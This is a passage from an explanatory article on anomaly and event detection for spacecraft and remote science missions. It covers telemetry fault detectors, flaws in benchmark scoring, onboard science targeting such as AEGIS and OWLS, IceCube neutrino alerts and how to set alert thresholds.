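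The test overstated the detector's precision, as Hundman and colleagues acknowledge. They evaluated each channel only for about five days around a known anomaly and left out channels with no anomalies. The SMAP test covered 429,735 one-minute values, equivalent to about 298 days of data from a single channel, and produced 10 false alerts. By a rough calculation, 700 channels would produce about 23 false alerts a day at the same rate, although quiet channels might produce fewer.

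SMAP's operators began a pilot with more than 700 channels in October 2017, running the detector on the ground as telemetry arrived. It found several confirmed anomalies, but false alerts were a major obstacle to wider use, and investigating even a couple of them could discourage engineers from using the detector. To reduce false alerts, the developers set a minimum severity for channels that raised too many alerts. If engineers had already rejected several alerts on a channel, they saw a new one only if it was more severe than the rejected ones.

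### Why published scores can mislead

Hundman and colleagues published their data, which became a common test for other detectors. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) argue that most of the examples in several popular datasets, including NASA's, have at least one of four flaws. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) lists these flaws as wrong labels, trivial anomalies, an unrealistic density of anomalies, and recordings that run until something fails.

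If an expert wrongly labels a normal stretch of data as anomalous, a detector that correctly raises no alert is scored as having missed an anomaly. *PaAno* (2026), which presents a detector for time series, notes that some readings labelled as anomalies in common test data are indistinguishable from normal ones.

Trivial anomalies are those that a very simple method can find. A fixed limit and a large neural network both score well on a test made up mostly of these anomalies, so the test can't show whether the network is worth using. If recordings usually end in a failure, a detector can also score well by flagging the end of every recording.

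The scoring method can inflate results even when the data are sound. Under a convention called point adjustment, a detector that flags any one reading in a labelled anomaly is credited with detecting all of them. In a set of 10,000 readings with one anomaly lasting 500 readings, a detector that flags 1 percent of readings at random would flag about five inside the anomaly and 95 outside it. Its precision would be about 5 percent and its recall 1 percent. Point adjustment counts all 500 anomalous readings as detected, which raises precision to 84 percent (500 ÷ 595) and recall to 100 percent. The chance that at least one random flag falls inside the anomaly is more than 99 percent.

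Hundman and colleagues scored whole events instead, counting each anomaly once however long it lasted. This avoids the inflated count, but a detector that raised one continuous alert over the entire recording would have perfect precision and recall, because the alert would overlap every anomaly and there would be no separate false alerts.

### The European benchmark

Kotowski and colleagues, a group of machine-learning specialists and spacecraft engineers, built the European Space Agency's benchmark to deal with these flaws. They collected telemetry from three missions but used two for testing, because the third had only a few trivial anomalies and many gaps in its data. They anonymized the mission names and measured quantities, so no one can use a physical model of the spacecraft.

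| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of record | 14 years | 3.5 years |
| Channels | 76 | 100 |
| Channels checked for anomalies | 58 | 47 |
| Anomalies | 118 | 31 |
| Rare normal events | 78 | 613 |

Rare normal events, such as commanded manoeuvres, calibrations and resets, look unusual but are expected. A reset that nobody commanded is an anomaly, so the same behaviour can fall under either label. Engineers' anomaly reports were a poor source of labels because they give approximate times, name few of the affected channels and often omit familiar events. The team therefore rechecked the whole record by hand and used several detection algorithms to look for events they had missed. They still expect some labels to be wrong.

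The main score reflects what spacecraft engineers said they needed most, which was few false alerts. It starts with precision counted by event and multiplies it by the share of normal time in which the detector stayed silent. A continuous alert would leave no silent time and score zero. The score then combines this corrected precision, P, with recall, R:

F<sub>0.5</sub> = 1.25 × P × R ÷ (0.25 × P + R)

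The formula gives precision more weight than recall. A detector with 80 percent precision and 40 percent recall scores 0.67, while one with the figures reversed scores 0.44. Hundman and colleagues reported an F<sub>0.5</sub> of 0.71 for their filtered detector, but the formula gives 0.86 for their published precision and recall.

Four further measures break ties on the main score. In order of priority, they are based on how well a detector names the right subsystem and channels, keeps to one alert per anomaly, times the start correctly and covers the anomaly's full duration. The engineers preferred an alert that came somewhat late to one that was early by the same amount, because if they check the telemetry and see nothing yet, they may think the alert is false and trust the detector less.

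Kotowski and colleagues trained standard algorithms on the first half of each mission and tested them on the second. They did this with a small group of channels and with the full set. The table shows the best result in each case.

| Test | Best method | Corrected precision | Recall | F<sub>0.5</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, 6 channels | Adapted Hundman detector with filter | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 |
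| Mission 1, all channels | Adapted Hundman detector with filter | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.061 |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | Isolation forest, which looks for readings that are easy to separate from the rest | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.949 |
| Mission 2, all channels | Limit at five standard deviations from normal | 0.203 | 0.972 | 0.241 |

On six channels of Mission 1, the adapted detector raised almost no false alerts but missed more than half of the events. On all the channels, it found most events, but its corrected precision was 5 percent, which can mean up to 19 false detections for each correct one. False detections increased partly because each extra channel adds a chance of error. If each channel had a 1 percent chance of a false alert on a given day, independently of the others, six channels would produce at least one false alert on 6 percent of days, and 58 channels would do so on 44 percent.

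The main results count both anomalies and rare normal events as events to detect, because none of the algorithms could explicitly separate the two. Mission 2 has 613 rare normal events and 31 anomalies, so a detector can score 0.949 there largely by flagging events the operators planned. An operator would call most of those alerts false. When Kotowski and colleagues scored the anomalies alone, no algorithm accurately detected the nine in Mission 2's test data.

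### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later detectors have raised the scores considerably, all on recorded data, but they used different tests and cannot be ranked against one another.

*A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes a detector that finished third in the European Space Agency's public competition on Mission 1, with an F<sub>0.5</sub> of 0.853. The detector learns from labelled anomalies by comparing each stretch of telemetry with short patterns taken from them, scoring each channel and then combining the scores. During the competition, entrants could see their results on 35 percent of the test data, where this detector came first with 0.931. A version that combined fewer time scales scored 0.856 on that part but 0.900 on the remaining 65 percent, so choosing between the two by their visible scores would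 have meant choosing the weaker one. The competition also counted rare normal events as correct detections.

Labelled anomalies are scarce early in a mission. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs no labelled anomalies and can start in the mission's second month. It retrains each month on the previous month's data and sets its threshold by fitting a statistical distribution to the most extreme 2 percent of scores. It reached 0.700 on Mission 1 and 0.698 on Mission 2. An unsupervised industrial system from 2025, which used a fixed training period, reached 0.424 and 0.882.

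Two details weaken the result. On Mission 2, the detector was free of false alerts for only 80.1 percent of normal time, so false alerts covered about eight of the 40 months tested. Alcarria and colleagues also chose a different type of model for each mission after statistically analyzing its complete record, including the months they then used for testing. They argue that a real mission could make this choice after a short warm-up period, but they did not test that.

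*Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.781 on all the channels of Mission 1 for a graph attention network, a neural network that learns which channels influence one another. This score can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.061 because the paper's formula leaves out the correction for time under alert. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports 97.7 percent accuracy for this network, but its own definition of accuracy gives 56 percent for the same precision and recall. Another model has identical results in every column for two missions. The result is weak evidence until someone reproduces it.

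### Detectors in operation and on small computers

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has used a machine-learning detector called ATHMoS in daily operations since 2022. It runs on the ground rather than aboard the satellites, and examines more than 1,000 telemetry parameters from the radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X.

ATHMoS divides telemetry into 90-minute windows, about the length of one orbit, and starts a new window every 30 minutes. It summarises each window as a set of features and measures how far these lie from their nearest neighbours in past data. One model covers the last year and updates weekly, while another covers the last month and updates daily. Because the windows overlap, a real event should affect several in a row, so the system does not give high priority to a single high score. It processes archived telemetry once a day, so an anomaly may be a day old before an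 engineer hears of it. This is soon enough for gradual wear but not for an emergency.

After three years, Helmsauer and colleagues said their main task was reducing false alerts. Many came from the way the software prepared the data. A smoothing method distorted the ends of regular, noise-free signals such as position readings, and ATHMoS flagged the distortions until the team replaced the method. Counters and fuel consumption, which only increase, also caused false alerts and now have their own rules. Status flags may not change for many hours, so an ordinary change looked unusual in a 90-minute window. In 2025 the team planned to lengthen those windows to 24 hours.

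Other false alerts came from manoeuvres and maintenance. Engineers can mark such a detection as normal and, once someone has verified the change, ATHMoS includes it in the next training run. A manoeuvre that happens once a year provides too few examples for this to work, so the team was developing a separate check to compare new detections with ones the engineers had already rejected.

Helmsauer and colleagues write that ATHMoS found all relevant anomalies in the period they analysed. They give no precision or recall figures, and an anomaly that neither the software nor the engineers noticed would not have counted as a miss. Their account is better evidence of what causes false alerts than of how many faults the system misses.

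A learned detector running on the spacecraft would not have to wait for contact with the ground, but it would have to share a small computer with other tasks. Helmsauer and colleagues report that fast onboard detection proved difficult in SESAM, a French experiment. DLR planned its own trial on CAPTn-1, a small satellite due for launch in 2026.

Limited memory may be less of an obstacle than it seems. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey, 2026) shrank three kinds of detector and tested them on recorded data from six channels of Mission 1. The best of the three used Hundman's prediction-and-threshold method with a newer type of network.

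| Prediction-and-threshold detector | Full size | Reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 2,043 KB | 59 KB |
| Multiply-and-add operations | 56.7 million | 0.35 million |
| Precision | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Recall | 72.3% | 61.6% |
| F<sub>0.5</sub> | 0.927 | 0.888 |

The reduced version would use 0.36 percent of the 16 megabytes of memory on a typical CubeSat, a small standardised satellite, but it would miss 38 percent of events instead of 28 percent. The F<sub>0.5</sub> score only partly reflects this loss because it favours precision. The memory and computing figures are estimates from a profiler, a program that analyses software's demands. They show that the detector should fit on such a computer, but they are not evidence that it has worked on one in orbit. Goetze and colleagues also allowed for slightly early detections in their scoring, which the European benchmark does not, so even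 their six-channel result is not directly comparable with the benchmark's 0.786.

A detector that only reports "anomaly" leaves the operator to find the fault. Hundman's approach uses a separate network for each channel, so an alert narrows the search to one channel. A network that reads many channels together gives less information about where the fault is. A 2026 method called peepholes is meant to recover some of that information. It was applied to telemetry from reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft, and to an autoencoder, a network that compresses a set of readings and then reconstructs them. A poor reconstruction suggests an anomaly.

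Peepholes takes the values the network computes internally as it processes the readings, condenses them into a short code and labels the code with a meaning. This can help identify an anomaly's type and locate its source. The evidence comes from offline analysis, not a flight trial. The designers think the method could run on board because it adds little computation, but they have not yet shown that its labels help an operator reach the right diagnosis.

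## Detecting scientific events on remote missions

A fault detector can compare a spacecraft's current readings with its past ones. Software that searches for scientific events often has less data to compare against, because missions visit places where nobody yet knows what is normal. The recordings it searches are also far larger than telemetry, and the spacecraft may never be able to send most of them.

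### Finding, ranking and noticing

Onboard science software finds known kinds of events, ranks data for transmission and flags anything unfamiliar. People often treat these three jobs as one. Ranking is useful when, for example, an orbiter takes 100 images of a moon each day but can send only 10 to Earth.

The software looks for known kinds of events, such as jets of gas, by comparing each image with a description or examples that scientists supplied. A false alert wastes one of the 10 places and may point the camera at nothing. If the software misses a brief event, it may be over before anyone can look again.

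Ranking puts all 100 images in order of expected value, and the orbiter sends the top 10. An error means ranking an image too high or too low, since the system doesn't give a yes-or-no answer for each one. A dull image in the top 10 does harm by pushing out a better one, but the same mistake does almost no harm on a day with spare transmission time.

Novelty detection looks for images that differ from those already collected. It needs no description of the target, so it can find a kind of event that nobody predicted. It also flags lens flare, corrupted files and odd lighting, which people then have to rule out. Missed events are hard to discover because nobody knows there was anything to look for.

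Scientists can still request a low-ranked recording while it stays on board. Suppose a spacecraft has 100 gigabytes of memory and makes 20 recordings a day of 1.26 gigabytes each. The memory fills in about four days, and each new recording then replaces an old one. If scientists take five days to receive a summary and request the original, the spacecraft will already have overwritten it. As with missed faults, the mission can estimate how often it loses useful recordings this way only if it sends home a sample of what the software rejected.

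### Volcanoes, floods and ice from orbit

The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment software on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite searched for known kinds of events for more than 12 years, until the mission ended in 2017. The satellite's Hyperion instrument recorded 220 bands of visible and infrared light. *Onboard Science Product Generation on the Earth Observing One Mission and Beyond* (Chien, Tran and colleagues, 2009) describes three detectors that each used up to 12 of those bands.

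The volcano detector looked for pixels hotter than about 400 kelvin, or 127 °C. To count as hot, a pixel had to have an infrared brightness within a set range, its brightness had to rise steeply between wavelengths of 1.65 and 2.28 micrometres, and the reading at 2.28 could not be an isolated spike. A second set of checks identified extremely hot pixels. The satellite then sent a map of both kinds. If there were too many pixels for the data allowance, it sent only the first in the list, so the largest eruptions could lose the most detail.

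The flood detector compared brightness at two wavelengths, after a separate program had removed clouds. The ice detector used an index that separates snow from bare ground:

index = (brightness at 0.56 µm − brightness at 1.65 µm) ÷ (sum of the two)

If snow reflects 80 percent of the light at the first wavelength and 10 percent at the second, its index is 0.78. Ground that reflects 20 and 30 percent has an index of −0.2. Chien and colleagues also trained a classifier on expert-labelled images as an alternative to the hand-written rules.

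The volcano detector took about five minutes to run, the flood detector 30 to 40 and the ice detector 40 to 50. The satellite could then reschedule its own observations within hours, whereas rescheduling them from the ground usually took a week, or several days in a rush.

After photographing Mount Erebus in Antarctica, for example, the software detected heat from the lava lake and scheduled more pictures. Without it, learning that a remote volcano was active could take months, according to JPL's *New software on NASA spacecraft monitors active volcano*. Detections by other satellites could also prompt the system to schedule images. One had already done so when a fissure opened on Ethiopia's Erta Ale volcano in January 2017. According to SpaceRef's *How AI captured a volcano's changing lava lake*, the images were on the ground by the time volcanologists needed them.

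Over the whole mission, JPL counted 67,104 images, 1,470 runs of an onboard science scenario and 257 positive triggers. The software therefore triggered in 17 percent of the runs, but these counts do not show its precision or recall.

### Dust devils and clouds on Mars

NASA's Spirit rover began photographing dust devils, small whirlwinds that lift dust, in March 2005. At first the team relied on luck to capture them. The Planetary Society's *Gusev dust devil, sol 459* describes a later method, in which Spirit took 21 images in a row and sent thumbnails of them all, along with a few at full size. People studied these and chose which other images the rover should send. The rover had to store all the images until it received their instructions.

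Later software on Spirit and its twin, Opportunity, made the first selection of images on board. The dust-devil detector looked for changes between images of the same scene, and the cloud detector looked for variations in brightness across the sky. These were the first programs to analyse science data on Mars. JPL's *Onboard Science* (2007) shows a 2 Mb cloud image beside the 512-byte thumbnail that marked where the software had found the cloud. Scientists can use such a small thumbnail to judge whether to request the full image, but it can't show them a cloud that the detector missed.

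### AEGIS and the choice of rocks

A rover that has just finished a drive may have hours of daylight and power left, but scientists cannot choose a rock until they have seen pictures of the new site. Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science, or AEGIS, lets the rover use that time. On Curiosity it aims ChemCam, and on Perseverance SuperCam. Both instruments can vaporise a spot of rock with a laser and analyse its composition. JPL describes a procedure with six main steps:

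1. The rover takes a picture with its navigation camera, or on Perseverance can reuse an earlier one.
2. Software traces edges in the picture and joins them into outlines of possible rocks.
3. It measures each rock's size, shape, brightness, orientation and distance.
4. It removes targets that are out of range or unsafe, for example because the instrument would point too close to the Sun.
5. It ranks the remaining rocks against a profile that scientists set in advance.
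6. It points the instrument at the best matches and takes the measurements.

A full run takes 2.5 to 7.5 minutes on the rover's 133 MHz processor. In a second mode, scientists choose the target and AEGIS corrects the aim. The pointing error is typically about two milliradians, or 6 millimetres at 3 metres, which is enough to miss a thin mineral vein.

AEGIS has chosen the kind of rock scientists wanted far more often than blind pointing would. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports that it did so more than 93 percent of the time over the last 2.5 kilometres of driving in the study, compared with about 24 percent expected without intelligent targeting. Over roughly the first four years of routine use on Curiosity, the rate was above 86 percent, compared with less than 20 percent for blind pointing. By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets on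 Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance.

These percentages measure how well the choices matched the scientists' preferences, but they don't count good rocks that AEGIS passed over. Blind pointing is also a weak baseline, although a fair one for the hours after a drive, when the scientists have no picture to work from.

JPL says the rate of ChemCam observations rose by 25 percent after AEGIS came into use, but the figures it gives, 255 laser shots per Martian day before and 311 after, amount to a 22 percent increase. Other changes in how the team ran the rover may also have contributed to the increase.

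One of the extra measurements, on a target chosen by AEGIS, was the highest chlorine reading ChemCam had ever made. The software had not recognised the chlorine, because it ranks rocks by appearance and distance. It found the unusual rock by measuring more rocks, and scientists then noticed the result. Roger Wiens, who led the SuperCam team, explained in *Pew pew! Perseverance rover on Mars picks its own prize rocks* that early results can alert scientists to an unusual composition before the rover drives away. On one occasion the results showed that local rocks lacked the chemistry the team wanted, so the rover moved on without spending time on a sample.

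### Dynamic Targeting

A satellite in low Earth orbit has much less time to choose where to point. JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) describes a method called Dynamic Targeting, in which a spacecraft looks ahead along its path, analyses the view and makes that choice before it arrives. JPL and two companies, Ubotica and Open Cosmos, tested the method on the small satellite CogniSAT-6 between July and September 2025.

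CogniSAT-6 has one camera, so it tilted forward 40 to 50 degrees, took a picture and swung back, all within 60 to 90 seconds. As it returned, a neural network marked the clouds in the picture. The software then chose the strip with the least cloud and calculated how far to roll the satellite, which it had to do within six seconds. The calculation had to account for Earth's rotation, which can move the ground sideways up to 42 kilometres in 90 seconds.

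The team had not anticipated that the steep view would misalign images taken in different colours. The early classifiers relied on combining these images, so the team switched to a classifier that used a single band.

CogniSAT-6 had made eight test runs by 29 August 2025. They showed that the sequence could work in the time available, but were too few to measure how many more clear images the method would produce. If the satellite makes a wrong choice, it misses the best view on that pass, and nobody on the ground could prevent it.

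A satellite could use the same approach to search for storms or eruptions instead of avoiding clouds. NASA (2025) also described plans to use one satellite's detections to direct another that follows it. JPL planned a year-long demonstration of such cooperation in 2026 and 2027, with an extension to 50 spacecraft.

### Looking for life with limited data

The Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor (OWLS) is JPL's prototype of an instrument suite that could look for microscopic life on icy moons such as Europa and Enceladus. One 20-second recording from its holographic microscope is 1.26 gigabytes. A proposed Enceladus lander would transmit 34,000 bits per second, so sending that recording would take 82 hours. *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* (Wronkiewicz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes software that summarizes each recording and ranks the summaries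 for transmission.

OWLS divides a water sample in two. It examines one part for cells with three microscopes. It uses heat and pressure to break open any cells in the other part, then tests that part for chemical signs of life with three instruments. One measures the balance between left-handed and right-handed amino acids. Life on Earth uses mostly left-handed ones, while ordinary chemistry tends to make both. Another, a mass spectrometer, separates molecules by mass and records them as a two-dimensional image of ion counts. A program called ACME searches that image for small molecules associated with life.

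The holographic microscope's program, HELM, looks for particles that swim. It subtracts the still background from each frame, treats clusters of changed pixels as particles and links their positions into tracks. It then takes 23 measurements of each track, including speed, changes of direction and differences from the other tracks in the recording. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, uses these measurements to estimate the probability that the particle is moving by itself rather than drifting with the water or being jostled by water molecules.

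A similar program, FAME, processes images from a microscope that shows particles glowing under a laser. The glow can come from chlorophyll or from dyes that bind to parts of a cell. FAME tracks the particles and records their colour and brightness.

HELM gives each recording a score based on its five best tracks. For each track, it multiplies the probability of swimming by the track's length in frames. It then adds the five results and divides the sum by the highest possible total. The table shows the calculation for three invented recordings of 300 frames.

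| Recording | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One certain swimmer, visible throughout | 1 × 300 ÷ 1,500 | 0.20 |
| Five doubtful tracks, each with a probability of 0.5 and lasting 200 frames | 5 × 0.5 × 200 ÷ 1,500 | 0.33 |
| Five certain swimmers, visible throughout | 5 × 1 × 300 ÷ 1,500 | 1.00 |

A single unmistakable organism can therefore rank below five doubtful ones. Wronkiewicz and colleagues assume that a properly concentrated sample with life in it will contain more than one organism. The formula fits that assumption but would work poorly on a mission where life was extremely sparse.

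Another program, JEWEL, decides the order of transmission. It lowers a recording's priority if the data are poor or if the recording resembles one already sent:

priority = score × data quality × (1 − α × similarity)

Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a recording matches the most similar one already sent. Scientists set α, also between 0 and 1, to control how much variety matters. Suppose two recordings both have perfect data quality. Recording A scores 0.8 and has a similarity of 0.9, while recording B scores 0.3 and has a similarity of 0.1.

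| α | Priority of A | Priority of B | Sent first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.29 | A |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.27 | B |

A high α gives the system a limited form of novelty detection. For HELM, similarity depends on nine numbers that describe the particles' sizes, speeds and displacements, so an organism with an unusual internal structure but an ordinary size and speed would not stand out.

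The lander would send the highest-priority summaries first and keep the rest.

| Part of the summary | Size |
|---|---|
| Motion history image, which shows when each pixel changed most | 355 KB |
| Small full-resolution pictures of tracked particles | 192 KB |
| Particle tracks | 116 KB |
| Data-quality checks | 4 KB |
| Ranking values | 0.2 KB |
| Total | 667 KB |

The total is about 1,900 times smaller than the recording. The parts overlap so that scientists can check one against another. They can also change the ranking or request the original recording if it is still on board.

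Wronkiewicz and colleagues tested HELM on 41 laboratory recordings in which people had labelled 778 tracks, 213 of them from swimming organisms. HELM's ranking had a correlation of 0.529 with the ranking calculated from the human labels. If there are no ties, this means HELM put about 76 percent of pairs in the same order as the human-based ranking. The test conditions were favourable because the team had chosen recordings without instrument faults.

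HELM overrated one crowded recording with a single real swimmer because it gave many other tracks probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. It underrated another recording with ten swimmers because the swimmers were faint, their tracks broke into pieces, and their slow curves were rare in the training data. In simulations, crowding cut tracking performance by more than half. HELM also relies heavily on comparing tracks with one another, so it is likely to do worse when only one particle is visible or when many cells swim in unison.

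A week of tests at Mono Lake, a very salty lake in California, went less well. The water held far more particles than HELM could track reliably. Several hours of recordings contained two organisms that clearly swam, visible for 12 seconds. Using the summaries, the team found them in about 10 minutes by looking at the motion history images. This is better evidence for the summaries than for the automatic classification. Nobody labelled every track, so recall could not be measured. The crowding affected FAME less, because few of the particles glowed strongly. FAME found about 23 times as many glowing particles in water from a depth of 5 metres as in water from 35 metres, as expected if most were algae that need light.

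Wronkiewicz and colleagues say that sending a false positive does no harm in itself, as long as real signs of life also reach Earth. They describe the harm as effectively infinite if false positives crowd the real signs out of the transmission, because the mission may then fail.

### Neutrino alerts from the South Pole

The IceCube Neutrino Observatory sends out its alerts quickly and leaves much of the checking until afterwards. Its light sensors, spread through a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice, record flashes from passing particles. Some flashes come from neutrinos, almost massless particles, that originated in distant galaxies, but many more come from particles created in Earth's atmosphere. Astronomers want to know about a likely cosmic neutrino at once so they can point telescopes at its source before it fades.

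Software at the South Pole selects neutrino candidates without human approval. According to *The IceCube Neutrino Observatory* (2017), the system first sends north a brief summary of each candidate, which triggers a public notice, and then sends the full record for closer study. *Results from IceCube* (2019) reports a median time of 33 seconds from a neutrino's interaction in the ice to the notice.

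Each notice gives the candidate's direction, its likely energy and its "signalness", the estimated probability that the candidate is a cosmic neutrino. It also gives the number of alerts expected each year with equal or higher signalness. *The Next Generation of IceCube Realtime Neutrino Alerts* (2019) points out that signalness depends on an assumed energy distribution for cosmic neutrinos, so changing that assumption changes the probability given to the same candidate.

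Since 2019, IceCube has divided its alerts into Gold and Bronze, with an average signalness (the probability that an event is a cosmic neutrino) of 50 percent and 30 percent respectively. It expected about 12 Gold and 16 Bronze alerts a year. At those rates, about 11 of the 28 would be cosmic neutrinos, a precision of 39 percent. IceCube knowingly publishes false candidates along with real ones because a false candidate takes up only some of a telescope's observing time.

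Larger computers then recalculate the direction from the full record, and people check by eye that the event does not look like a rare kind of background. Within a few hours they publish a revised notice or retract the alert. *The IceCube Realtime Alert System* (2016) specifies that a revision keeps the event's number and raises the revision number by one, so that observatories know which message it replaces. Reducing retractions was one reason for the 2019 changes, according to *ASAS-SN follow-up of IceCube high-energy neutrino alerts* (2022).

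Even if an alert is not retracted, the neutrino may not be cosmic, because an atmospheric neutrino can leave the same kind of track. Astronomers later associated an alert from September 2017 with a possible source, the flaring galaxy TXS 0506+056. But when *IceCat-1* (2023) compared 275 events that met the alert criteria with catalogues of X-ray and gamma-ray sources, the number of matches was consistent with chance.

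### From an unusual signal to a discovery

An unusual signal can come from the instrument itself. During OWLS's development, someone bumped a microscope while it was recording, and such movement can make drifting particles appear to swim. If the instrument worked properly, scientists still have to establish what in the environment caused the signal.

In 1976 NASA's Viking landers added a nutrient solution containing radioactive carbon to Martian soil and detected radioactive gas. The experimenters had expected this result if microbes were present, but most scientists came to attribute it to reactive chemicals in the soil. An alert reporting the gas would have been correct, but one announcing life would probably have been false.

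*Call for a framework for reporting evidence for life beyond Earth* (Green et al., 2021) proposed the Confidence of Life Detection scale to describe how far such evidence has progressed. The right-hand column below applies the scale's seven levels to a hypothetical sighting of swimming particles on Enceladus.

| Level | Requirement | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A signal that life is known to produce | Tracks that resemble swimming |
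| 2 | No contamination | Control samples without cells from Earth |
| 3 | Life could produce the signal in that environment | Water in which swimming cells could survive |
| 4 | All known non-biological sources are implausible there | Tests that exclude currents, bubbles and vibration |
| 5 | A second, independent sign of life | A strong imbalance between left-handed and right-handed amino acids |
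| 6 | Later observations rule out alternatives that people proposed after the announcement | New samples that exclude a newly suggested chemical reaction |
| 7 | Independent observations of behaviour that the biological explanation predicted | A later mission that sees the cells respond to food as predicted |

One objection to level 4 is that there may be non-biological explanations nobody has thought of yet, a problem Vickers and colleagues (2023) stress in *Confidence of Life Detection*. Excluding every known non-biological source means little if scientists have barely explored what chemistry can do on an icy moon. Level 6 deals with some alternatives suggested later, but evidence could pass level 4 mainly because few people had looked for other explanations.

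The scale also starts from signals that known life produces, so a very different kind of organism might not reach level 1. Evidence may not arrive in the order of the levels. For example, a lander could find two independent signs of life before anyone had ruled out contamination. The levels are not probabilities, so moving from 4 to 5 might change a scientist's confidence much more than moving from 2 to 3.

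Green and colleagues offered the scale as a starting point for discussion, and it can be useful even if these objections remain unresolved. Scientists can use it to report findings that fall between "nothing" and "life", and to identify which evidence is still missing.

Onboard software could report a possible level 1 signal, but the higher levels need control samples, other instruments and people to propose and test other explanations. Wronkiewicz and colleagues say such software should not claim to reach scientific conclusions. Bethany Theiling, who works on onboard science at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, told WTOP in May 2026 that her team wants scientists to understand why a system produced its result, instead of hearing "just trust me, we found life".

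The wording of an alert can separate detection from interpretation. "Three particles moved against the flow for eight seconds; estimated probability of self-propulsion 0.7; vibration check passed" describes what the instrument recorded, what the classifier estimated and one check on the data. "Possible microbes" adds an interpretation, and "life detected" presents it as fact. If scientists later trace the motion to an air bubble, they would have to retract "life detected" altogether, but they could correct the first message by revising the probability and still use the measured tracks.

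## Setting the alert threshold

An estimate such as "probability of self-propulsion 0.7" triggers an alert only if it exceeds a threshold that people set beforehand. A lower threshold misses fewer real events but produces more false alerts. When real faults are rare, even a threshold that looks strict can produce hundreds of false alerts for each real one.

### Why rare faults lead to mostly false alerts

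Suppose that software samples 76 telemetry channels every second, and each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alert. The software processes 76 × 86,400 = 6,566,400 samples a day, so it raises about 6.6 false alerts a day, or 197 in 30 days. If one real fault occurs in that time and recall is 95 percent, the expected number of correct alerts is 0.95:

precision = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 197) = 0.5 percent

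The software classifies about 99.9999 percent of samples correctly, yet it raises roughly 200 false alerts for every real one. To reach 50 percent precision, it could raise only 0.95 false alerts in 30 days, or about 4.8 per billion samples. Precision depends as much on how often faults occur as on the detector. With ten real faults in the same 30 days, it would rise to 4.6 percent.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, note that precision is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. Air traffic control provides examples, as its software warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a system in West Africa that raised 315 such alerts in 11 months, 313 of which experts judged false. In the United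 States, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of these alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at the centres that handle aircraft en route.

A stricter threshold raises precision but lowers recall. The table shows this for an invented detector that scores a spacecraft's health once a day. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for normal days and on 3 for days with a fault.

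| Threshold | Recall | Normal days with a false alert | Precision if 1 day in 100 has a fault | Precision if 1 day in 1,000 has a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 2.3% | 27% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.13% | 79% | 27% |
| 4 | 16% | 0.003% | 98% | 83% |

For the rarer fault, the team has to raise the threshold from 2 to 3 to get the 27 percent precision that the more common fault has at 2. This lowers recall from 84 to 50 percent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with a false alert.

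### Weighing a false alert against a miss

Let p be the probability, given all the available data, that an event is real. Let C<sub>false</sub> be the cost of a false alert and C<sub>miss</sub> the cost of a miss, and assume that correct alerts and correct silences cost nothing. Raising an alert then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C<sub>false</sub>, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C<sub>miss</sub>. The alert is the cheaper choice when

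(1 − p) × C<sub>false</sub> < p × C<sub>miss</sub>

Solving for p gives the rule:

p > C<sub>false</sub> ÷ (C<sub>false</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>)

As a health example, suppose a false alert about a slow leak in a fuel valve takes engineers 20 hours of work, and a missed leak does damage equivalent to 1,980 hours. The software should then raise an alert when p exceeds 20 ÷ 2,000, or 1 percent. With these figures, the 76-channel detector would do more harm than good. Over 30 days, its false alerts would take up about 3,940 hours, and its expected 0.95 correct alerts would save only 1,881.

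Suppose that following up a false report of a flaring galaxy wastes three hours of telescope time, and astronomers would give up nine hours to avoid missing a real flare. The threshold is then 3 ÷ (3 + 9), or 25 percent. If the same threshold applied to IceCube's neutrino alerts, astronomers should respond to both a typical Gold alert, which has a 50 percent chance of being real, and a typical Bronze alert, which has a 30 percent chance. At a busier observatory, where the three wasted hours are worth twice as much, the threshold would be 6 ÷ (6 + 9), or 40 percent, and only the typical Gold alert would justify a response.

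Nobody knows precisely how much harm a false alert or a missed leak does. If the missed leak could do damage worth anywhere from 180 to 19,980 hours, the threshold could be from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. The harm also changes over time. For example, the tenth false alert in a week may do more harm than the first, because engineers have begun to doubt the system.

The assumption that correct alerts cost nothing fails when help would arrive too late. If a correct alert costs C<sub>hit</sub>, the threshold becomes

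C<sub>false</sub> ÷ (C<sub>false</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub> − C<sub>hit</sub>)

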